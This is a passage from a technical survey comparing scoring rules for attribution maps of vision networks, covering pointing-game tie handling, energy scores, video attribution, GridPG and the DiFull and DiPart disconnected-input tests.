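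Several of the methods are variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and splits each neuron's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. LRP-ε adds a constant that damps weak contributions, LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive ones, and AttnLRP extends LRP to a transformer's attention layers. The paper's own method, the Routing Game (RG), generalizes another LRP rule. At a low "temperature" setting, it concentrates the attribution on the strongest paths through the network.

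### Ties in the pointing game

LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into about 80 superpixels, irregular patches of similar colour. They hide different combinations of patches, fit a simple model to the changes in the network's output, and give each patch one importance value. So all the pixels in the patch with the highest value tie for the map's maximum. The median number of tied pixels is above 1,000 for both methods on all three networks.

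The paper computes its scores with Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, which counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies inside the mask. Suppose 400 pixels tie and 100 of them are inside. The map gets a full hit, and it would still get one if only a single pixel were inside. If the tester instead drew one of the 400 pixels at random, the expected score would be 100/400, or 0.25. With *M* for the set of tied pixels and *R* for the mask, the two scores are

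$$\text{tie rule} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |M \cap R| > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \text{one random pixel} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M|}$$

A map with a single highest pixel gets the same score however ties are handled, so the tie rule makes scoring more lenient only for coarse maps. The 15-pixel tolerance in TorchRay, Facebook's code, also makes scoring more lenient, but equally for every method, because the scoring function accepts only one point per map.

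*Playing the network backward* repeats the pointing game in two other ways to measure how much ties matter. One uses the expected score of a random tied pixel. The other averages every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels before finding the maximum, so that all maps have the same resolution. Each entry below gives the scores for the tie rule, the random tied pixel and the averaged maps, in that order.

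| Method | ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 / 0.833 / 0.903 | 0.954 / 0.826 / 0.894 | 0.965 / 0.825 / 0.912 |
| LIME | 0.897 / 0.693 / 0.786 | 0.972 / 0.826 / 0.899 | 0.926 / 0.729 / 0.844 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.830 / 0.823 / 0.920 | 0.873 / 0.862 / 0.959 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 / 0.873 / 0.968 | 0.692 / 0.692 / 0.908 | 0.842 / 0.842 / 0.958 |
| LRP-ε | 0.834 / 0.834 / 0.904 | 0.832 / 0.832 / 0.906 | 0.775 / 0.775 / 0.880 |
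| AttnLRP | 0.855 / 0.855 / 0.926 | – | – |

Under the tie rule, KernelSHAP and LIME take the first two places on all three networks. When the tester draws a single pixel instead, neither leads on any network. On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP drops to fifth of 14 methods and LIME to tenth. On ResNet-50, they drop to fifth and ninth of 12. They drop least on VGG-16, where they tie for second, 0.006 behind LRP-ε. That gap amounts to about three photographs, which is too small to call LRP-ε the winner there.

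The superpixel methods' hits are mostly genuine, though. Dividing LIME's one-pixel score on ViT-B/16 by its tie-rule score gives 0.77, so when the winning patch touches the object, on average 77% of the patch lies on it. For KernelSHAP the figure is 87%. The tie rule counts these partial hits as full ones, which is enough to put the two methods on top.

Averaging over cells raises most scores because it is also a lenient test. This is clearest in the attention-based methods, whose maps already have one value per 16 × 16 patch. One of them, TIBAV, scores 0.878 under the tie rule, 0.784 for a random pixel, and 0.878 again after averaging. The winning cell must therefore still count as a hit when only part of it overlaps the mask. Averaging gives fine-grained maps the same benefit.

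LRP-γ gains the most from averaging on VGG-16. Its score rises from 0.692 under the tie rule, the lowest of the 13 methods, to 0.908, which is joint fourth. Its brightest pixel often misses the object even though the brightest small area touches it. Averaging shrinks Grad-CAM's lead over LRP-γ from 0.138 to 0.012 on VGG-16 and from 0.031 to 0.001 on ResNet-50, so most of that lead came from the difference in resolution. Grad-CAM still leads LRP-ε on ResNet-50 (by 0.098 under the tie rule and 0.079 after averaging), and LRP-γ still leads the other LRP variants on ViT-B/16.

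The averaged version seems the fairest of the three for comparing coarse and fine maps, provided the objects are much larger than a cell. With small objects, it would have the same weakness as a wide tolerance. The tie rule is hard to defend for this comparison, since a method could improve its score just by using bigger patches.

### Peak and energy

The energy score doesn't need a rule for breaking ties. If half of a superpixel lies on the object, half of its attribution counts. The table below gives the rank correlation between the energy score and each of the other scores. These correlations are new calculations from the paper's published results, using one configuration per method. For methods with settings to tune, it is the configuration that localized best on a separate validation set.

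| Network | Methods | Pointing, tie rule | Pointing, one random pixel | Pointing, averaged maps | Top 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 14 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| VGG-16 | 13 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, a large part of the apparent disagreement between peak and energy came from the handling of ties. For ResNet-50, breaking ties by choosing one random pixel raises the correlation between the two rules from 0.46 to 0.74 on the same maps and masks.

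Ties don't explain the low correlations on VGG-16. Much of the disagreement comes from two methods. RG ranks first on energy and tenth in the pointing game, while LRP-γ ranks fourth on energy and last in the pointing game. Without them, the one-pixel correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.76, but this isn't a valid estimate of agreement because the two methods were excluded after the results were known. The energy scores on VGG-16 are also close together. All except RG's 0.685 lie between 0.522 and 0.613, with 95% intervals of roughly ±0.02, so the order of the methods in the middle is uncertain.

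RG's ranking depends the most on the scoring rule. It has the highest energy score on all three networks (0.711, 0.685 and 0.719), and the paper found that its lead over every baseline was statistically significant. But in the pointing game with one random pixel, it ranks sixth on ViT-B/16, tenth on VGG-16 and eighth on ResNet-50. On VGG-16, it also ranks second to last by the share of its top 1,000 pixels that fall on the object. A paper that reported only energy scores could therefore present RG as the best localizer available.

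RG's lead may partly reflect a wider search for good settings. The search covered 672 combinations on ViT-B/16, while no baseline there had more than 54 and several had only one. However, RG's settings were chosen on 50 separate photographs and then used unchanged on PASCAL VOC 2012, where RG again led on energy, with 0.459 against 0.413 for TIBAV, the best baseline.

The pointing game on PASCAL VOC gives a very different order. KernelSHAP leads with 0.793, followed by LIME with 0.785, TIBAV with 0.729 and GAE, another attention-based method, with 0.712. RG scores 0.562. The four leaders all produce maps made of constant patches, so they benefit from the tie rule. The two corrected versions of the pointing game cover only ImageNet-S, so it is unknown how much of this lead would remain under them.

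### One method at different settings

Comparisons between methods do not show which features of a map make a scoring rule favour it. The paper also reports how changing one setting affects a single method, which narrows down the possibilities. The method, listed in the table as the Stopping Game, is related to the plain gradient and has a "risk aversion" setting that reduces the influence of neurons whose activity is sensitive to noise.

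| Method and network | Change of setting | Energy | Pointing game | Top 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG, ViT-B/16 | temperature 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.691 → 0.723 | 0.830 → 0.816 | 0.812 → 0.746 |
| RG, VGG-16 | temperature 1 → 0.5 | 0.618 → 0.626 | 0.749 → 0.653 | 0.695 → 0.628 |
| Stopping Game, VGG-16 | risk aversion 0 → −2 | 0.554 → 0.620 | 0.827 → 0.703 | 0.802 → 0.681 |
| LRP-ε, ResNet-50 | ε 0.5 → 2 | 0.603 → 0.637 | 0.775 → 0.699 | 0.714 → 0.683 |

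In each row, energy improves while the two scores based on the highest pixels get worse. However, all three scores rise when RG's temperature on ViT-B/16 falls from 1 to 0.5, with energy going from 0.461 to 0.691 and the pointing game from 0.628 to 0.830. They move in different directions only at temperatures below 0.5.

All four changes suppress weak or unreliable contributions. This raises the energy score if it removes faint background attribution, which has no effect on the pointing game. Because the changes apply at each layer within the network, they can also move the map's peak, which sharpening a finished map would not do. This explanation fits the numbers, but the paper doesn't test it directly.

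The differences are large enough to affect how methods are tuned. LRP-ε on ResNet-50 scores best at a setting of 2 by energy, but at 0.5 by the pointing game. Choosing 0.5 over 2 lowers the energy score by about 3 points and raises the pointing game score by nearly 8. If a paper tunes a method with one rule and then compares it with other methods under a different rule, part of the reported difference may be due to the tuning.

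### The same boxes on video

*READ* found a similar split with boxes instead of masks. The paper explains the predictions of VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers that read a clip as one long sequence and carry information forward in a running state. Its method, also called READ, breaks the final state down into the contributions of individual video patches. The main competitor is MambaLRP, which adapts LRP to this kind of network.

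The paper's spatial tests use 300 clips from Something-Something V2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects. All three scores use the boxes around hands and objects in 4,645 frames of these clips. The columns are for the tiny, small and medium versions of VideoMamba. Each entry gives the share of frames with the peak inside a box, the overlap (IoU), and the share of energy inside the boxes, in that order.

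| Method | Tiny | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.89 / 0.36 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.36 / 0.83 |
| READ | 0.84 / 0.34 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.33 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.33 / 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.74 / 0.24 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.24 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.24 / 0.64 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 / 0.29 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.29 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.28 / 0.67 |
| Centre of the frame | 0.70 / 0.32 / – | 0.70 / 0.32 / – | 0.70 / 0.32 / – |
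| Random map | 0.44 / 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.19 / 0.49 |

MambaLRP scores highest on peak and overlap, and READ scores highest on energy. This pattern holds for all three network sizes, but the networks are closely related and the clips are identical, so the three results are not fully independent. Of the two weaker methods, Integrated Gradients scores higher than Layer-CAM on peak but lower on overlap and energy. Across the four methods, the rank correlation between peak and energy is 0.6 at every size, and overlap has a correlation of 0.8 with both.

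A random map has 49% of its energy inside the boxes, so the boxes must cover about half of the frame. The overlap score keeps only the top 25% of each map, so even a perfect map could reach an IoU of only about 0.25/0.49, or 0.51. MambaLRP's 0.36 is about 70% of that maximum. READ's 0.33 is barely above the 0.32 obtained by marking the centre of the frame without using the network.

READ's maps are much more concentrated than MambaLRP's. On this dataset, half of READ's attribution falls in 1.9% of the cells the paper divides the clip into, compared with 6.6% for MambaLRP. Those few cells dominate the energy score. The overlap score weights every cell in the top quarter equally, so for a READ map it mostly measures the order of cells with very little attribution. That may be why READ does well on the energy score and poorly on the overlap score.

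It is less clear why READ's peaks miss more often. The paper checks the peak separately in each frame, so a misplaced peak in a nearly blank frame lowers the score as much as one in the most important frame. If the energy score pools attribution over the whole clip, a misplaced peak in a nearly blank frame would barely affect it.

The paper also tests localization in time, using COIN, a set of instructional videos in which annotators marked when each step of a task begins and ends. The target is an interval, and the three scoring rules are much the same: whether the highest-scoring frame falls inside the step, what share of the positive attribution falls inside it, and how well the top 25% of frames overlap with it. READ scores highest on all three at every network size. With the small network, READ scores 0.533, 0.595 and 0.238, and MambaLRP scores 0.473, 0.550 and 0.219.

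MambaLRP's measured performance still depends on the scoring rule. Its peak frame falls inside the step in 47% to 50% of clips, no better than the 44% to 52% for random maps, but 55% to 57% of its attribution falls inside the step, above the 50% expected by chance. One likely reason is that its attribution peaks at the first frame in 7% to 13% of COIN clips, compared with about 3% by chance. A false peak makes the clip fail the peak test but takes only part of the attribution away from the step.

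### Box scores and human accuracy

An older experiment compared scoring rules with a task outside localization. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to judge whether a network's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbations, others saw the three most similar training images with the same label, and another group saw the output of a salient-object detector, which highlights whatever stands out in a picture without using the classifier.

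The study scored the maps against the same ImageNet boxes in three ways: the pointing game, IoU, and weakly supervised localization. The last is the pass-or-fail test that Zhang and colleagues also ran, in which a box around the thresholded map needs an IoU above 0.5 to pass. It is closely related to the plain IoU score but less informative, because an improvement in overlap from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the result and one from 0.55 to 0.90 does not. For both methods, the best map threshold for this test was 0.05, the lowest value tried, which suggests that maps covering a large area score better on it.

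Nguyen and colleagues concluded that all three scores "correlate poorly" with people's accuracy when they worked with the network. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether the scores rank methods similarly, because it included only two attribution methods, too few for a rank correlation to mean much.

The weak link to human accuracy is easier to understand from the accuracy figures themselves:

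| What participants saw besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap showed no statistically significant differences in usefulness, so there was hardly any difference for a localization score to predict. On Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds, people who saw extremal perturbations did significantly worse than people who saw no map.

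The boxes also have little bearing on the hardest part of the task, which is catching the network's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues computed box scores only for photographs that the network had classified correctly, but it had misclassified two thirds of the study's images, half of them because of deliberate tampering. To catch those mistakes, a participant needs to know whether the animal has the features of the breed on the label. A heatmap that covers the whole dog gets a good box score but doesn't help the participant judge this.

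## Grids of images and networks with disconnected inputs

The grid pointing game (GridPG) places photographs of different classes side by side to test whether an attribution map changes with the class. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* introduced the test in 2021 to compare the maps built into a new type of network with those of existing attribution methods. The built-in maps scored highest. A year later, Rao and colleagues, two of whom had helped design GridPG, argued that the test can give correct maps low scores. They proposed altering the network so that most of the grid can't affect the output, which means any attribution to that part is wrong.

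### How GridPG works

1. The tester selects images that the network classifies correctly and confidently on their own. The 2021 experiments used the 500 images from CIFAR-10 and 250 from TinyImageNet, two collections of small images, with the highest scores for their true class. Rao and colleagues used ImageNet validation photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.
2. The tester tiles the images into an *n* × *n* grid in which no class appears twice. The 2021 grids were 3 × 3. Rao and colleagues used 2 × 2 grids of 448 × 448 pixels.
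3. The trained network processes the whole grid as one image, and the attribution method explains the score of one class that appears in it.
4. The tester divides the positive attribution inside that class's cell by the positive attribution in the whole grid.
5. The tester repeats the last two steps for the other classes. Rao and colleagues arranged 2,000 photographs into 500 grids and so obtained 2,000 maps per method.

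A network trained on single photographs can process a grid because convolutional layers accept images of any size. These layers turn the grid into one large array of features. The classifier scores the positions in this array, and the network averages those scores into one number per class.

Selecting images that the network classifies confidently matters because a method can't be expected to highlight a photograph that the network doesn't recognise. *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021), an extended version of the original GridPG paper, notes that the score becomes random if all the images in a grid receive similarly low attribution. Every method is tested on the same network and images, so the selection doesn't favour any of them. But the results cover only easy images, and a method might behave differently when the network's confidence is low.

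### Maps that ignore the class

Suppose a method gives the same map whichever class it explains, as Attention Rollout does. Each cell then holds a fixed share of the attribution, and the shares add up to 1. When every cell takes its turn as the target, the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n^2}\frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)} = \frac{1}{n^2}$$

where *x_i* is the *i*-th cell. This is exactly the chance level, however well the map traces the objects. A class-blind map can do well on masks, so a high mask score doesn't guarantee a high GridPG score.

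The median of such a map's scores can be lower than chance. If the four cells hold 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the attribution, the mean score is 25% but the median is 17.5%. This may explain why the median score fell below 0.25 when Rao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM and most of its relatives to the input layer. The maps seemed to pick out edges in all four photographs regardless of class, so a photograph with many strong edges would take a large share of the attribution each time. Rao and colleagues also gave a score of 0 to any map without positive attribution, which could lower the median further.

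GridPG does not measure how well a map locates the object within its cell. A map that covers the right cell evenly and leaves the others blank scores 1. On a single photograph, a map that was just as even would score only at chance when compared with a mask of the object.

Counting the whole cell makes sense because a network may rely on an object's surroundings, such as the snow behind a husky. A map that highlights them scores lower against an object mask but not under GridPG.

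### The two dogs

GridPG assumes that the evidence for a class lies in that class's own cell. Rao and colleagues show a grid where this fails. It has one kind of dog in the upper left and another in the lower right, and the network classifies each photograph correctly when given it alone. But the two dogs share simple visual features, so when the network is given the whole grid, the lower-right dog also raises the score for the upper-left dog's class.

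In a grid with two dogs, Occlusion highlights both. GridPG counts the attribution to the second dog as an error, even though covering that dog changes the class score. Rao and colleagues found the same difficulty in the lowest-scoring maps from Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient. Many of these maps highlighted features in other cells that the network could plausibly have used, so they could not tell whether the method or the network was responsible for the low scores.

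Rao and colleagues don't estimate how often a grid contains similar-looking classes. Roughly 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so if the photographs were spread evenly over the classes, about 7% of 2 × 2 grids would contain at least two dogs. Similar birds, snakes and vehicles would raise the share of affected grids. Still, lookalikes probably can't explain why a method scores near chance on nearly every grid. They matter more when comparing two good methods, because a few percentage points can decide which ranks higher.

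### DiFull and DiPart

Rao and colleagues' main remedy is DiFull (full disconnection), which passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and places the resulting features side by side. Each cell has its own copy of the classifier, which keeps the original weights for that cell's features and sets the weights for all other features to zero. No pixel outside the upper-left cell can affect the upper-left output, so any attribution for that output outside the cell is certainly wrong.

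DiPart, or partial disconnection, is a milder version. The convolutional layers process the whole grid together, as in GridPG, and only the classifiers are separate. Each convolution combines neighbouring positions, so a feature near the edge of a cell can still depend on pixels just across the border. This makes the guarantee weaker, but the convolutional part of the network does not need to change.

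For both tests, Rao and colleagues put different photographs of the same class in the upper-left and lower-right corners of each grid. They built 1,000 grids from 4,000 photographs and scored only those two corners, which again gave 2,000 maps per method. Repeating the class exposes any method that highlights everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it, because such a method will highlight both corners. If it divides its attribution evenly between them, it scores 0.5, or 0.33 after correction for chance.

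### Results on VGG11 and ResNet18

Rao and colleagues tested eleven methods on VGG11 and ResNet18, two convolutional networks that were already old in 2022. They applied each method to the input image, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. Their paper shows the scores as box plots, and the table below summarizes how they describe the results.

| Method | GridPG, input layer | GridPG, final layer | DiFull |
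|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients | near chance | high, similar to Grad-CAM | near perfect at every layer |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | near chance | weak | near perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | median below chance | high | very poor at the input, lower than on GridPG at the final layer |
| Occlusion | good on about half of the maps | similar to Grad-CAM | near perfect, slightly lower at later layers |
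| RISE | good on about half of the maps | poor on about half of the maps | good on about half of the maps |

At the middle layer, both Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient still do poorly on GridPG.

Gradient methods succeed on DiFull because of how the test is designed. The derivative of an output with respect to a pixel that can't affect it is zero, so these methods give disconnected cells no attribution. Their scores drop slightly at later layers only because enlarging a coarse attribution map to the size of the image spreads it across cell borders.

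Grad-CAM fails because it averages derivatives over the whole grid before using them. Let *A^k_p* be the value of feature map *k* at position *p*, and *y* the output for the upper-left cell. Input×Gradient's attribution at *p* is

$$\sum_k A^k_p\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_p}$$

which is zero wherever the derivative is zero. Grad-CAM instead computes one weight α_k per feature map by averaging the derivative over all positions. The disconnected positions contribute zeros to this average, but the upper-left cell makes it nonzero. Grad-CAM then applies the same weight everywhere, so the lower-right photograph lights up if it activates the same feature maps, as a photograph of the same class usually will. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that keeps a separate weight for each position, doesn't have this problem and localizes almost perfectly on DiFull.

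Occlusion also does well because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. It scores somewhat lower at later layers because its patches straddle the borders between photographs. A patch five positions wide spans more than a third of the width of ResNet18's final 14 × 14 array. RISE hides random parts of the whole grid and gives equal credit to all the pixels a mask leaves visible, so irrelevant pixels receive attribution whenever they are visible alongside relevant ones. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks and found similar results with 6,000 in a subset of their experiments.

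DiFull and DiPart gave very similar scores. The clearest differences were for gradient methods and Layer-CAM near the input, where a thin strip of attribution can appear just outside the target cell in DiPart. The overall similarity suggests that in GridPG, one photograph influences another's score mostly through the shared classifier and averaging step. It also means that DiPart adds little information beyond DiFull, at least for these networks.

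### What a perfect DiFull score is worth

A method can pass DiFull without showing which part of a photograph mattered, as the plain gradient at the final layer of ResNet18 does. The network averages its final features over all positions and then applies a linear classifier, so the gradient is the same at every position. On GridPG, the gradient map is therefore constant over the whole grid and scores exactly 0.25. On DiFull, it is constant inside the target cell and zero elsewhere, so it scores nearly 1.

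For the same reason, DiFull can't rank gradient methods against each other. A gradient map multiplied by random positive numbers would still get a perfect score.

Failing a test with disconnected inputs is more informative than passing one, because attribution to a disconnected cell can't be correct. But cutting connections doesn't by itself explain why Grad-CAM scores lower on DiFull than on GridPG, because the DiFull grids also repeat a class. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to the repeated photograph. On an intact network, highlighting both copies would be right, because both would affect the output. If a DiFull grid had four different classes, Grad-CAM at ResNet18's final layer should score roughly as well as it does on GridPG, because its weights would be the same up to a constant factor. Rao and colleagues didn't report this condition, which would separate the effect of changing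 the network from the effect of changing the grid.

The drop still points to a weakness in Grad-CAM, whose map can show where evidence for a class exists without showing whether the network used it. This matters when a network has learned to use only one region of the image, which is the practical case Rao and colleagues have in mind.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers normally apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and Input×Gradient to the image. Grad-CAM then has to explain only the classifier, whereas Input×Gradient has to explain the whole network. Rao and colleagues argue that this is unfair to Input×Gradient, and they split the network into two parts:

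$$f_{\text{full}}(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

The network is split into two parts, *f_pre* and *f_explain*. *f_pre* is treated as preprocessing, and every attribution method is applied to the input of *f_explain*. Moving the split allows all the methods to be compared at any layer.

At the final layer, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients localize about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG. On ResNet18 this is what the algebra predicts. With *N* positions and classifier weights *w_k*, the class score is

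$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \sum_k w_k A^k_p + b$$

The derivative with respect to every *A^k_p* is *w_k*/*N*, so Input×Gradient's attribution at position *p* is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_k A^k_p$. Grad-CAM's weight α_k is also *w_k*/*N*, so its map is the same sum without the negative values, which GridPG discards anyway. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same result because the rest of the network is linear. The three methods can differ only through details such as how the tester enlarges the maps.

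At ResNet18's final layer, three methods agree because they are nearly the same calculation. The result for VGG11 is more informative because several nonlinear layers follow its last convolution, so the formulas differ.

The choice of layer can also reverse the relation between GridPG and DiFull. Rao and colleagues report no rank correlation between the two tests, but their descriptions fix enough of the order to calculate one for five methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Suppose each method is at its customary layer. Grad-CAM then ranks first on GridPG, and the four gradient methods take places 2 to 5 in some order. On DiFull the gradient methods tie for first, with an average rank of 2.5, and Grad-CAM ranks fifth. The correlation is

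$$\rho = \frac{-5}{\sqrt{10 \times 5}} \approx -0.71$$

whatever the order of the gradient methods on GridPG. If all five methods are applied to the input layer instead, Grad-CAM falls to last place on GridPG as well, because its median is below chance while the gradient methods are near or slightly above it. The correlation becomes +0.71.

Because of the four-way tie, these two figures depend entirely on Grad-CAM's rank, and they aren't estimates for all eleven methods. They still show that a statement such as "GridPG and DiFull disagree" is incomplete unless it specifies the layers. At the customary layers, the two tests rank Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient in opposite orders.

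Comparing methods at the same layer is fair only in that each method has to explain the same amount of the network. The methods weren't all designed for every layer. Grad-CAM's failure at the input layer is well known and has little bearing on how people use it. Input×Gradient loses its fine detail, the main reason to prefer it, when it is applied at the final layer. Rao and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between explaining more of the network and obtaining a well-localized map.

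### Smoothing the maps

Input×Gradient's poor GridPG score at the input layer comes partly from how GridPG treats negative values. Suppose the target cell has two neighbouring pixels with attributions of +5 and −4, and another cell has two with +4 and −5. GridPG discards the negative values and gives a score of 5/(5 + 4), or 56%. Adding neighbouring values first gives the target cell +1 and the other cell −1, which raises the score to 100%. The map therefore contains information about the target's location that GridPG loses by discarding negative values before they can cancel positive ones.

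Rao and colleagues therefore blurred the maps before scoring them, using a Gaussian filter *K* pixels wide with a standard deviation of *K*/4. In piecewise linear networks such as VGG11 and ResNet18, Input×Gradient's values add up to the class score, apart from bias terms (constants added at each layer). Summing the values in a small region thus gives a reasonable estimate of that region's net contribution.

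On VGG11, blurring greatly improved the GridPG scores of both Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, and wider filters worked better. With *K* = 257, Integrated Gradients at the input layer scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. On ResNet18, blurring helped Integrated Gradients but not Input×Gradient.

Rao and colleagues suspected that blurring Input×Gradient didn't systematically help on ResNet18 because the network uses batch normalization, which centres the values passing between layers around zero. Centring changes the sign of many values, so the sign of a pixel's contribution no longer indicates whether it supports the class. Much of that information moves into the bias terms that Input×Gradient leaves out. To check this, they tested a version of VGG11 with batch normalization, and blurring didn't systematically help there either. This is good evidence for the explanation,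 because the two versions of VGG11 otherwise share the same design.

Blurring also brings the gradient methods closer to Grad-CAM on individual grids. Rao and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the GridPG scores of Grad-CAM at the final layer and those of the blurred methods at the input layer:

| Method and network | No blur | *K* = 33 | *K* = 65 | *K* = 129 | *K* = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
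| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input×Gradient, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input×Gradient, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

These correlations compare two methods across many images within one test. A value of 0.80 means that the two methods tend to do well and badly on the same grids, but it doesn't show whether GridPG and another test would rank methods alike. It suggests that a low score often has a cause the methods share, such as a similar-looking object in another cell that the network uses. The correlation falls between *K* = 129 and *K* = 257 even though GridPG scores on VGG11 keep rising, so the blur that gives the best score isn't the one whose scores correlate most with Grad-CAM's.

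Blurring spreads some attribution into neighbouring cells. Rao and colleagues describe the resulting loss on DiFull as slight. For a map that fills the target cell evenly, one can calculate that blurring alone would lower the DiFull score from 1 to roughly 0.9 with *K* = 129 and 0.8 with *K* = 257. Maps concentrated near the middle of a photograph would lose less.

SmoothGrad is an older way to reduce speckle. Rao and colleagues applied it to both methods with 15 noisy copies per image, tried noise levels from 1% to 30% and kept the best setting. Blurring still scored higher on GridPG in every case except Input×Gradient on ResNet18, and it requires no further runs of the network. But blurring also makes GridPG scores harder to compare between papers, because two papers can report very different scores for the same method on the same network if only one uses blurred maps.

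### Four cells or nine

Rao and colleagues compared 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 grids on CIFAR-10, using a VGG11 with its last two convolutional layers removed because the images are only 32 pixels wide. The methods followed the same trends as on ImageNet. Scores were generally lower on the 3 × 3 grids, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the task being harder.

Some of that drop is arithmetic. Suppose the target cell receives *r* times as much attribution as each of the other cells. The score is then

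$$\frac{r}{r + n^2 - 1}$$

With *r* = 9, the score is 0.75 on a 2 × 2 grid and 0.53 on a 3 × 3 grid. The map distinguishes the target from any other cell equally well in both cases, but the larger grid has eight wrong cells instead of three. The scores still differ after correcting for chance, at 0.67 and 0.47. A 3 × 3 score from the original GridPG experiments is therefore not comparable with a 2 × 2 score from Rao and colleagues, even after correction.

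The ranking of methods is less likely to change, because a higher *r* always gives a higher score. If adding photographs leaves each method's *r* unchanged, the ranking stays the same. It could still change if similar-looking photographs affect some methods more than others, since two photographs are more likely to look alike in a grid of nine.

### Seven networks and a way to fool DiFull

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, repeated the tests on seven convolutional networks, including the much deeper ResNet152. The main trends held for all seven. On GridPG, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients improved steadily from the input to the final layer, while Grad-CAM did poorly until close to the final layer.

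The extension also added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scored highly on GridPG at every layer, but only with some settings. With LRP-γ, localization was poor when γ, the extra weight on positive contributions, was 0.01 or less and good when it was 0.1 or more. The best-performing version followed only positive contributions. Rao and colleagues think that this version largely carries the final layer's good localization back to the image. They point out that it leaves out the negative contributions that also shaped the output, so a high GridPG score can come from ignoring part of what the network computed.

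LRP also passes DiFull in the ordinary setup, but Rao and colleagues constructed a network on which it fails. They added a layer with two neurons. One collects everything from the disconnected cells with a positive sign, and the other collects the same amount with a negative sign. The two cancel, so the network's outputs are exactly the same as before. But LRP in its positive-only form assigns relevance only through the positive neuron. If the target cell contributes 5 units and the two neurons contribute +100 and −100, about 95% of the relevance goes to the disconnected cells.

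This example shows that a method's DiFull score can depend on how a network is written down as well as on what it computes. It isn't evidence that LRP usually goes wrong, because no one would build the network in this example by accident. Rao and colleagues call DiFull a "coarse sanity check" that any faithful method should pass but an unfaithful one can pass too.

### The case for each design

Each DiFull output is exactly what the original network would compute for one photograph on its own, so DiFull hardly changes how the network classifies. It is artificial because the attribution method also has to account for the other photographs in the grid, which have no effect on that output. This weakens the usual argument for GridPG, which is that it leaves the trained network intact whereas DiFull alters it.

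GridPG keeps the network's weights but gives it an input unlike its training images. The grid is twice as wide as a normal input and contains four unrelated objects with sharp seams between them. The effect is strongest in VGG11, whose classifier takes a 7 × 7 block of features, the amount that one photograph produces. According to Rao and colleagues, GridPG slides this classifier over the whole array of features, which for a 2 × 2 grid gives 8 × 8 = 64 positions. Only four of these line up with a single photograph, while 24 cover parts of two photographs and 36 cover parts of all four. Most of the scores that make up VGG11's output on a grid therefore come from mixtures of photographs that did not occur in training.

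The uncertain target seems to be a smaller problem on average than the example of the two dogs suggests. At ResNet18's final layer, Input×Gradient splits the class score exactly into contributions from each position, apart from the bias. Its high GridPG score there means that most of the positive evidence comes from the target cell. So when a method scores near chance on the same grids at the input layer, the network's use of other cells is unlikely to be the main reason. Noise in the method, or positive and negative values cancelling out, is a better explanation.

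GridPG is more useful for ranking methods, since it separates those that tie on DiFull and gives higher scores to maps that change with the class. Small differences in GridPG scores mean little, because similar-looking images can account for them. DiFull is better suited to ruling methods out, so averaging the two scores would be a mistake.

GridPG has remained in use, for example in Gairola and colleagues' 2025 work, and a related test, Focus, also scores maps on mosaics of photographs. The detailed results from 2022 and 2023 are now mostly of historical interest because they cover only convolutional networks. Rao and colleagues left vision transformers to future work. DiFull would carry over to a transformer fairly easily, since each photograph could still go through the network separately. DiPart would not work on a standard vision transformer, because attention would mix the four photographs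 before the features reached the separate classifiers.

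## Grid and object tests on the same vision transformers

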